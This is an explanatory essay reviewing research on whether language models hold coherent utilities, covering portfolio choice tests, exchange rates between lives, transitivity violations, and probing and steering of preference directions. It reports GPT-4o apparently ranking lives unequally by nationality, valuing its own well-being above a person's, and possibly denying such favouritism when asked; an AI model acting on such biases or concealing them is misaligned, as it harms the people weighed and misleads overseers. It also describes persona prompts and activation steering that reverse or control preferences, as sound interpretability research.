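Buchanan and Foster studied choices between investments, which are convenient because two numbers describe each option completely. In a typical prompt, the model answers "A" or "B" to choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. They tested twelve models, using 170 possible portfolios. They read the logits of the seven models with public weights, including Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, and mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers for the five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

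They turned six axioms into scores, where 1 means that the model satisfies the axiom perfectly:

| Axiom | What the score measures | Range across twelve models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Probability that the answer is one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How equally the model treats two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Whether it favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
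| Transitivity | Whether its choices among three portfolios avoid a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Whether a gradual change from a worse portfolio to a better one passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same after the addition of a third that is worse than both | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models do well on monotonicity and transitivity, which depend only on which option the model favours. They score much lower on reflexivity and independence, which depend on how strongly the model favours an option. Gemma 4's average score for independence is 0.122. In a single comparison, that score would mean that a useless third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ordering of the portfolios is relatively stable but the intensity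 of their preferences isn't.

The low reflexivity scores come from a preference for one position on the list. That preference decided none of the choices in which one portfolio had both better return and better risk, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of equal estimated utility. This is consistent with the idea that a model expresses indifference by picking a fixed letter. But position can also distort the estimated size of a gap, depending on how researchers correct for it. Suppose a model prefers x by 1 logit and favours whichever option is listed first by 3. Then x has an advantage of 4 when listed first and a disadvantage of 2 when listed second. Averaging the logit differences in favour of x correctly gives 1. The model chooses x 98% of the time in the first position and 12% in the second, so averaging the choice frequencies, as Mazeika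 and colleagues do, gives 55%, which implies a logit gap of only 0.2.

The paper's closest evidence on whether the difference splits is how well a formula for utility fits the logits. Buchanan and Foster gave each portfolio the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is its expected return, σ its standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Differences in this utility explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open models' logit differences on pairs chosen to make the estimates precise, and 48% to 71% on random pairs. Sampling noise can't account for the rest, because the researchers read the logits directly, but the formula may be wrong. If each portfolio could take any value instead of the one the formula gives it, the fit would be at least as good, so the lower figures don't prove that the difference fails to split.

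Large differences in utility may fall short of the sum of smaller ones, as in the trio where 1.2 and 0.8 led to 1.5. In all seven models, one unit of utility corresponded to a smaller logit difference on the chosen pairs, which tended to be far apart, than on the random ones. For Gemma 4, the conversion factor κ was 1.48 on the chosen pairs and 2.03 on the random ones. A wrong formula could also produce this pattern. The transitivity score can't settle the matter, because it uses only the signs of the three differences.

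The conversion factor κ also varied between models, from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4. This difference could reflect how sharply each model separates the letters in any multiple-choice question, so it doesn't establish that Gemma 4 puts nearly forty times as much weight on returns. The risk parameter β is a ratio, so κ cancels out of it. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011.

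But β depends on the wording of the prompt. Consider a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%. Under the formula, the safer one has the higher utility if β is above about 0.0046. Ministral 3 8B had a β of 0.0114 with the standard prompt and 0.0043 when the same figures appeared in a compact list, so its estimated utility would be higher for the safer portfolio with the standard prompt and for the riskier one with the list. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same change of format reduced β from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost no aversion to risk.

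Buchanan and Foster also improved the scale by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each towards a chosen β, with a penalty whenever d(x, y) + d(y, z) differed from d(x, z). On new pairs, the utility formula then explained over 99% of the variation in the logit differences, and β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. So a network can have an almost perfect interval scale for portfolios, at least after being trained to have one.

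### What lotteries add

Lotteries can be used to check the gaps between utilities without relying on choice frequencies alone. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each as they did to the other options. They compared this utility with the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. On average, the two were closer in more capable models.

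A match of this kind is evidence about the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose a model's fitted utilities agree with Ann's, so that $40 and the coin flip for $100 both have utility 0.5. Squaring all the utilities preserves their order but lowers the flip's to 0.25, while the average for its prizes (0 and 1) is still 0.5. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that, of all the utility functions that rank the options correctly, only those with the right spacing pass the test. If choice frequencies and lotteries give the same spacing across many outcomes, the gaps are unlikely to be just a by-product of the Thurstonian formula.

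The strength of this evidence depends on the lotteries. If two prizes have utilities only 0.4 apart, any value between them is within 0.2 of the midpoint, so a model would do well just by ranking the lottery between its prizes. A 50–50 lottery is also easy, because a model could pass by averaging its reactions to the two prizes and ignoring the probabilities. A model would be less likely to pass by accident if the prizes were far apart in utility and the odds were 90 to 10.

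A model might also recognise the format of an explicit lottery and apply the textbook rule. To address this, Mazeika and colleagues used implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events described without probabilities. One was "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". Its utility should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner if a Democrat wins. The error again fell with capability, and its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.68. This is better evidence that a model's utilities combine with what it knows about the world. However, the test requires sensible probabilities for the candidates, because some set of weights will match any value between the utilities of the least and most preferred winners. The lottery results give some support to an interval scale in the more capable models, and more than held-out accuracy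 does.

### From utilities to exchange rates

The most controversial use of the numbers is to work out how much of one good a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for different quantities of the same good, such as the lives of N people from a particular country. They then fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The parameter a determines how quickly utility rises with quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit.

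The exchange rate between two goods comes from setting their utilities equal. If both have the same a, then a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂, and rearranging gives

N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

With a = 0.5 and a gap of 1.15 between b₂ and b₁, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10. Small errors in the gap change the rate a lot because the gap is in the exponent. An error of 0.3 multiplies or divides the rate by e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the true rate could be from 5.5 to 18. Mazeika and colleagues exclude a good if the mean squared error of its curve is above 0.05. A curve just inside that limit typically misses the utilities by about 0.22, though the error in b should be smaller because the curve averages over several quantities.

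If the goods have different values of a, the exchange rate between them changes with quantity. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0 for the first good, and a is 0.5 and b is 1.15 for the second. One unit of the second good is then worth about 6.8 units of the first. But 100 units are worth about 315, or about 3.2 each, and at 10,000 units the rate falls to about 1.5.

The logarithmic curve can be interpreted in more than one way. Taken literally, it means that going from one life saved to two is as good as going from a million to two million. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner derived a logarithmic law of sensation by treating equally noticeable differences as equal sensations. Similarly, if a language model distinguishes quantities by their ratio, a fit based on how easily it confuses them could produce a logarithmic curve even if the model valued every life equally.

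Mazeika and colleagues concluded from such curves that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They found a similar rate between Christian and atheist lives, and reported that GPT-4o values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked outright.

Critics objected that "willing to trade off" is too strong. GPT-4o compared descriptions of states of the world, and nobody gave it a decision in which ten people would die so that one could live. The logarithmic curve and the Thurstonian model are both reasonable tools, but fitting them doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if it had to allocate medicine. This objection seems right, and it would be more accurate to say that GPT-4o's answers to this type of question fit a curve on which ten American lives and one Japanese life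 have about the same utility.

But an exchange rate doesn't always depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. If GPT-4o is indifferent between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, its answers should split evenly once the order of the options averages out. Even an ordinal scale can record such a tie. The logarithmic curve is necessary only for quantities that the researchers didn't compare directly. So the reported rate is easy to check, and it could hold even if the curve turned out to be wrong.

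In later tests, the rates depended heavily on how the question was worded. The original template left open the possibility that both events would happen. When a critic reworded it to make the options mutually exclusive, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. GPT-4o mini also chose saving lives over receiving $30 in more than 99.9% of cases. The new wording arguably describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't be the same. This is a fair defence of the measurements, but it also means that the original rates don't carry over to a direct choice between two groups of people.

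One writer read the original results as showing that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones, and reran the method on newer models. The online magazine Pirate Wires republished the rerun, in which only one of the newer models, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, came close to treating people equally across race and sex. Unequal rates are therefore not unique to GPT-4o, but because the rerun used the same method, any problem with the wording of the questions would affect its results too.

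Reasoning makes a difference too. One of the researchers behind the original study has said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models can reason before they answer. In the portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's aversion to risk by nearly half but made its bias towards the first option much stronger. A hospital that consulted a language model about scarce medicine would presumably let it reason, and would describe the patients and the consequences of each choice. The ten-to-one rate comes from single-letter answers, given without reasoning, to a question that didn't describe the patients or the consequences.

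## Whether the choices fit one scale

The questions behind GPT-4o's exchange rates allow only "A" or "B" as an answer, so a model that would call a kayak and a pet parrot equally good still has to pick one. Someone made to name her favourite number under 20 may well name the same one next week, even if she has never cared about it. Some of the consistency in a model's forced choices could likewise come from a stable habit of answering in a certain way when it has no preference.

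### Letting the model decline

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, two at a time. Besides choosing one of the values, a model could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total, depending on the model.

These rates may not apply to the 500 outcomes in the original experiment, because whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, whereas $10,000 is better than an asteroid impact in nearly any case. But the results show that a forced format can turn mostly neutral answers into what looks like a full set of preferences.

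Mahajan and colleagues had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas and ranked the 16 values by how often the action that served each one won. When both tests forced a choice, Llama 3.1 405B's ranking from the dilemmas had a correlation of about 0.2 with its ranking from the abstract comparisons. When the model could answer neutrally about the abstract values, and the researchers left those answers out, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing a choice where the model would otherwise have answered neutrally had apparently added noise. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to rank the values.

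Mahajan and colleagues also cite *Randomness, not representation* (2025), by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, as evidence that answers to binary questions are highly sensitive to framing and to the constraints of the task.

### Position as a sign of indifference

A model forced to choose can still respond neutrally by always picking the same letter. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and record a tie.

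They point out that order effects are rarer in larger models, and that those that remain tend to favour the same letter across all the low-confidence pairs. The better fit after averaging over the two orders is weaker support than it seems, because averaging would cancel a constant tendency to choose "A" even if that tendency were an error. GPT-4o's choices about the car are better evidence, because position mattered at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000.

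But a model can lack a clear preference between two things without valuing them equally. Like the traveller choosing between Paris and Rome, GPT-4o might still show no clear preference if the $3,000 became $3,100. No utility function can give the car the same value as both sums if the model prefers $3,100 to $3,000, as it presumably does. Mazeika and colleagues describe results for only three sums, so their example doesn't settle whether GPT-4o values the car and $3,000 equally or can't compare cars with money over a wide range of sums.

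### Making an outcome better

A model that picks A over B should also pick an improved version of A over B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from the original experiment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each outcome, three worse and three better, by changing the quality or magnitude of one property. They deliberately kept quantity fixed, so a variant could turn a poor generator into an excellent one but not into five generators. GPT-5.5 then checked that each outcome's seven versions had a clear order, and 100 of these "ladders" passed. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, answering 20 times per pair, 10 with each option first.

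For each ladder and each fixed statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. On average, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. The figure ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no post-training, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

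| Model | Curves without a fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with capability. They acknowledge that the effect of size is hard to isolate, because developers often train smaller models to imitate larger ones.

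Under this measure, even a drop from ten wins in 20 to nine fails a curve, but a perfectly flat curve passes, so a model that rejects all seven versions every time gets full marks. Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, so some of its high score may come from not responding to the improvements. The score for GLM-4.5 Base is probably too low, because the researchers read its probabilities directly and even a tiny dip counted as a fall. Curves without reversals still accounted for 96% of the variation in its win rates.

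Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether a version's place on its ladder helps predict choices left out of the fit. They took pairs of answers, one where the model had picked the ladder outcome and one where it had rejected it. Their formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the places. So the models' choices do depend on how good an outcome is, but small differences that show up when two versions are compared directly often don't show up when each is compared with something unrelated.

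### Changing the role or the setting

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?" This kind of rewording still presents the model with the same decision. Changing the role or the setting can affect the utilities much more.

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a player who cared only about money would offer nothing. One version of the prompt asked the model to advise Player A. Another described the game in the third person and told the model to take the role of Player A. A first-person version had it divide the pot with the user. These are the estimated offers when the prompt didn't ask for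 reasons:

| Model | As an adviser | As Player A | With the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low offers in the adviser role are easy to reconcile with one set of values, since an adviser may act on a duty to look after the client's money. Mistral Small 3.1's other two offers are harder to reconcile, because it plays for itself both times but offers the user much less than it offers a stranger called Player B.

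The researchers also recast the game as a currency trade, with a trader deciding what discount to offer a buyer. The payoffs had the same structure, but the offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero. This needn't be inconsistent either. Someone can want to share money fairly with another person and see no reason to give a bank a discount, and a single utility function can represent both attitudes if the outcomes include who benefits. Alternatively, the currency version may have stopped the models from recognising the game, since several of their explanations referred to academic research on games of this kind.

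When the framing stayed the same, the size of the pot hardly affected the share a model offered. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent preferences, which seems right within each framing. Fitting one function to all the framings would give an average that might not match how the model behaves in any of them.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

The choices might not fit one scale even when the wording stays fixed. Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick x over z at a rate at least as high as the higher of those two rates. If the rates are 60% and 80%, for example, the model must pick x over z at least 80% of the time.

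The condition holds if the outcomes lie on a single scale. Let u(x), u(y) and u(z) be their positions, and suppose that the probability of choosing one outcome over another is an increasing function F of the gap between them. The gap from x to z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z. Neither of these is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either, and F gives it at least as high a probability. This argument works for any increasing F, so if the condition fails, replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another increasing function won't help. The falls in the ladder curves also violate the condition, provided that the model picks the better version in a direct comparison.

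*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the condition on seven open-weight models and four tasks. The models compared the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes and the funniness of jokes. In the fourth task, based on the Moral Machine experiment about self-driving cars, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, with four prompts and in both orders.

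For every trio, the researchers measured how far the third probability fell short of what the condition requires. To estimate how much shortfall would arise by chance, they computed each item's average win rate and fitted the best non-decreasing curve from the gap between two items' win rates to the probability of choosing one over the other. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve. In nearly all cases, the real answers violated the condition by more than chance could explain.

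The violations persisted when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time, but their size varied greatly. The typical shortfall exceeded the simulated one by about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. A single scale is strictly false in the second case too, but the error is so small that hardly anyone using the numbers would notice it.

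### What unequal noise can explain

The researchers write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, including Thurstone's. This is true under their definition, which gives every option noise from the same distribution. But Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome, and then the condition can fail. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 9, 0.01 and 0.01. The Thurstonian formula gives:

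- P(x over y) = Φ(1/√9.01) = 63%
- P(y over z) = Φ(1/√0.02), which is almost exactly 100%
- P(x over z) = Φ(2/√9.01) = 75%

Strong stochastic transitivity would require x to beat z almost every time, but the value of x varies so much that it falls below z in a quarter of the comparisons. The study's simulations used a single curve for all pairs, which leaves out this possibility. A violation can therefore count against Bradley–Terry and still be compatible with the kind of scale that Mazeika and colleagues fit.

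Unequal variances can't explain every pattern of choices, though. The standard deviation of the difference between x and z is never more than the sum of the standard deviations for the other two pairs, so x must beat z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z, whichever is less frequent (63% here). Majority cycles are also impossible. A normal distribution is symmetric, so x beats y more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher, whatever the variances are. A cycle would therefore require an option's mean to be higher than itself.

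The study includes a cycle of this kind from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When it had to choose whom to sacrifice, the model usually picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No Thurstonian scale reproduces these majorities. Independent noise with differently shaped distributions could reproduce them, since there are sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. But a higher mean would then no longer indicate which outcome the model usually picks. Cycles were rare in GPT-4o's answers. The near-universal rejection isn't evidence that they are common, because the test combines them with milder violations.

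### Several orderings in one model

Rankings that are each consistent can produce a cycle when combined, as in Guala's example of a hiring committee. If one member ranks the candidates x, y, z, another y, z, x, and a third z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. A language model that followed each ranking in a third of its answers would choose x over y, y over z, and z over x 67% of the time, so its preferences would appear cyclic.

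The researchers suspect that something similar happens in language models, which learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values and then from many annotators' ratings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales. On each comparison, the mixture selects one scale with a fixed probability, called its weight, and chooses according to that scale's scores, or sometimes chooses at random. The effective number of scales depends on the weights, so two equally weighted scales count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits in which the estimation didn't converge.

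| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Fitting the human answers to the moral dilemmas took 2.6 scales. The most common one, with a weight of 59%, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals, and another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's answers fit one scale, which resembled the most common human one (correlation 0.68).

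A single scale was enough in eight of the 28 fits. One of these was for Gemma 4 31B's choices about half-lives, which nevertheless clearly violated strong stochastic transitivity. A mixture of scales can't explain violations in a fit with only one scale, so they must have another cause, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate. The largest numbers in the table are also uncertain, because the mixture allowed at most five scales and the method was reliable only up to four in simulations.

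To check that the extra scales weren't just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. For jokes and city populations they were small or absent, although most of the models had more than one scale there too.

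A model's choices may fit several scales because it is confused about some items, even if it has only one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third on two of its population scales and 41st on its main one. The model seems to be confused about Denver rather than torn between different views of what makes a city large. The researchers call such cases structured confusion. A Thurstonian scale could represent much of this confusion by giving Denver a large variance. The study compares the mixture only with Bradley–Terry scales, which lack separate variances for each item, so it doesn't show that several orderings predict better than one ordering with some very uncertain items.

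### High accuracy without a single scale

These results are compatible with the average held-out accuracy of 94.4% that Zhou and Ackerman found for fitted utilities. Accuracy depends only on which option wins the majority in each pair, while strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how large the majorities are.

Suppose a model follows the ranking x, y, z in 80% of its answers and y, z, x in the other 20%. It will pick x over y 80% of the time, y over z every time, and x over z 80% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require x to beat z every time. But the ranking x, y, z predicts the majority choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100%, even though a fifth of the answers come from a ranking that puts x last. A Thurstonian scale on which only x has a large variance would give practically the same percentages, so we couldn't tell from choices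 among these three outcomes which account is right.

Accuracy changes little even when the choices form cycles. If a model ranks 50 outcomes perfectly, except that it picks the worst over the best, only one of the 1,225 pairs is wrong and the accuracy is 99.9%. That pair still creates 48 three-outcome cycles, because each outcome in between forms one with the best and the worst. A researcher who wants to know which of two outcomes GPT-4o will usually pick can reasonably ignore defects like these. They matter more for exchange rates calculated from the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

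### What a mixture means for each view

The representational view is compatible with a mixture of orderings. Several weighted utility functions then summarize the choices more accurately than one does, much as an average voter is a poor summary of a divided electorate. The researchers' only claim about mechanism is that the models behave as if their choices came from several orderings. Researchers who average the scales should be careful when comparing models, since two models can have the same average even if their separate scales differ.

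On the dispositional view, a model can have a stable tendency to pick x in 70% of cases, whatever produces that percentage. Guala's hiring committee had such a tendency, and a vote produced it. But saying without qualification that the model prefers x is misleading, because a user normally gets one answer, and in three cases out of ten it will favour y.

A mixture matters more for the causal view, because the network would then have no single quantity for the fitted utility to measure. Whether a model could actually switch between scales depends on how it answers. If it reasons before choosing, a random word early on can lead it to think about the athlete's age or the executive's status, so it may apply a different standard each time. When a model such as Qwen 2.5 14B answers directly, the only randomness is in the software's draw of the answer, so the model can't switch orderings between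 answers unless a change in the prompt causes it. Qwen 2.5 14B's mixture of 4.5 scales for half-lives must therefore describe either differences between prompts or a single computation that doesn't reduce to one value per isotope.

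## Whether a graded value is represented inside the network

Researchers who have a model's weights can test whether it computes a value for each option. They can record its activations while it reads an option, then change those activations and see whether its choice changes.

The causal view needs more than a number in the activations that resembles the fitted utility. Gilg and colleagues test for an evaluative representation with three conditions:

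1. The internal quantity predicts which options the model prefers.
2. It changes when the model's preference changes, even if the option stays the same.
3. Altering it changes the choice.

Their example of the difference between evaluating and describing is an ice cream, which a system can represent as good or as cold. Either representation might predict who buys ice cream on a hot day. On a freezing day the ice cream is just as cold, but fewer people want one, so only the representation of how good it is should change.

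### What a probe can read

A linear probe is a weighted sum. At any one layer, the network holds a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on for each token. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the list has 5,376 entries. The probe calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Researchers choose the weights and the constant b so that the scores match the fitted utilities of some options as closely as possible, then check the scores of other options. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can use the probe for steering by adding a positive multiple of the weights to the activations, which raises the score.

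Mazeika and colleagues took the first step by training probes to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations for that outcome alone. They then used these estimates to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose. In larger models, the accuracy of the best layer's probe approached that of the ordinary fit. The activations for a single outcome contain no "A" or "B" to copy, so the probe must be using information about the outcome itself.

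But this meets only the first condition. Suppose a model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests. A probe that detected only the topic would predict many of the model's preferences. Larger models also represent topics in more detail, so the probe's accuracy would rise with size whether or not the models represented value. A probe would also find utilities in the memory of the table machine, which never computes any.

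A probe that predicts utilities may partly be reading a correlated feature, such as gender in Sainath's *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (2026). Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose which of 15 demographic groups should benefit from a policy such as better healthcare. Sainath then looked for a direction in the models' activations that predicted the groups' utilities from neutral sentences, such as "A Black woman walks to the grocery store". When tested on each group in turn after training on the other 14, the direction explained 62% to 89% of the variation. But it partly aligned with the direction that separates women from men, with a cosine of 0.37 to 0.50, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions. All three models ranked women above men of the same race, so a probe that read only gender would get part of the ranking right. Sainath didn't alter the activations,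 so we don't know whether the direction affects the choices.

A linear probe also can't show that the network gives each option a separate value. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, makes this point about probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred. Scoring the difference between two replies is the same as "reading a price tag off each reply and subtracting". The probe has this form even if the network compares the options feature by feature, as Guala's car buyer does. Kirin also found that comparisons between pairs can make a probe look better than it is. An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe, but new measurements on the same model and data gave about 61%.

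### A probe for preferred tasks

Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which include real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting utilities to choices between tasks, they gave the model each task on its own and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model wrote anything. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

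On the test tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.867 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.943 for Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other 13. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872, while a probe that had learned only which topics the model prefers would have done much worse.

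As a further check, they trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns a passage into numbers summarising its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen, and the gap was wider for the left-out topics. The encoder is much smaller than either model, though, so part of the gap could come from its capturing less about what the tasks involve.

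### Changing the preference but not the task

For the second condition, the researchers changed what the model preferred without changing the task. In the simplest version, they added a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the change in probe score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. A descriptive probe might produce this correlation by matching praise of cheese in the prompt with a task about cheese. So the researchers also used prompts that gave the model opposing preferences about a task's subject and its type. For example, a model told that it loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious would get a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88.

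An even smaller change altered one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to say that the character was either fascinated or bored by something, such as talks on AI. The probe picked out the matching task from among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

The most dramatic change came from a persona called Damien Kross, whose prompt says that he enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and followed each request with a response that fulfilled it. They read the probe at the end of the response. These are the average scores of the harmful tasks minus those of the harmless ones in Gemma:

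| | Probe on Gemma | Probe on the text encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The encoder processed the same conversations, including the description of Kross, but still scored harmless tasks higher. This suggests that Gemma's reversal came from how the network evaluates tasks as Kross, rather than from the content of the conversation alone. A persona called Aura, which claims to have an inner life but isn't cruel, narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks without reversing it.

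The reversal appeared only in Gemma, however, and only at the end of the completed response. The evil persona narrowed the gap in Qwen at both points, and in Gemma when it had read only the request, but harmless tasks still scored higher. The encoder isn't purely descriptive either, because an instruction to lie reversed its scores for true and false statements. So both models meet the second condition well for particular interests, but the evidence from the evil persona is less consistent.

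### Changing the activations

Testing the third condition requires steering. While Gemma was choosing between two tasks, A and B, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for A's text and subtracted it from the activations for B's. When the change was 6% of the activations' typical size, Gemma picked A in about 99% of its answers, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering worked almost as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

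Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down reliably made Gemma choose the other, but steering one up helped only slightly. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise their value. They acknowledge that they chose 6% after seeing the results, and that 38 of the 150 pairs shared a task with the pairs used to choose the layer. Neither seems likely to explain a change from 1% to 99%.

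Another experiment examines how a value might turn into a choice. The researchers recorded Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message, then copied them into a run with the same two tasks in the opposite order, a technique called patching. Patching every layer changed Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller set, it changed the choice in 84% of cases. That rate fell to 31% when the researchers also replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, but only to 75% when they instead renamed the options from letters to numbers. They tentatively conclude that the end of the message stores a decision that is partly about a position and partly about the particular tasks.

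Steering the text of the tasks worked best between layers 17 and 26, while patching the end of the message worked in later layers, mostly 28 to 34. The causal view would predict this order, because the network should evaluate the options before it selects one.

### Where prediction and control come apart

Qwen's preferences are even easier to predict than Gemma's, but the same steering method barely affects them. The difference between pushing a task up and pushing it down was 94 percentage points in Gemma and 6 in Qwen. Much larger pushes raised Qwen's figure to 17 points at most, with no steady trend. The pilot used only ten pairs, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Gilg and colleagues suggest that such models may respond less to steering at a single layer.

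Another possible reason is that the best direction for predicting something may not be the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probes with a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for two classes of examples. For concepts such as truthfulness, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46, though the researchers could steer 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe's direction for the same side effects. If only the component along the difference of averages affects the answer, steering with the probe should be about a third to two thirds as effective. That alone wouldn't explain a fifteenfold difference between Gemma and Qwen, unless Qwen's probe points much further from the useful direction. Steering Qwen with the difference between its average activations for tasks it likes and tasks it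 dislikes would be a fairer test.

Even in Gemma, several directions carry information about preferences. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted the utilities of new tasks almost as well. They could repeat this several times. The later probes did badly on topics left out of their training, so they probably relied more on each task's topic.

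The researchers also removed the original direction while Gemma was choosing. Even at the layer where steering works best, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, though many should have changed if Gemma relied on the direction to compare tasks. Removing a random direction changed more choices. So Gemma can choose without this direction, even though altering it can control a choice.

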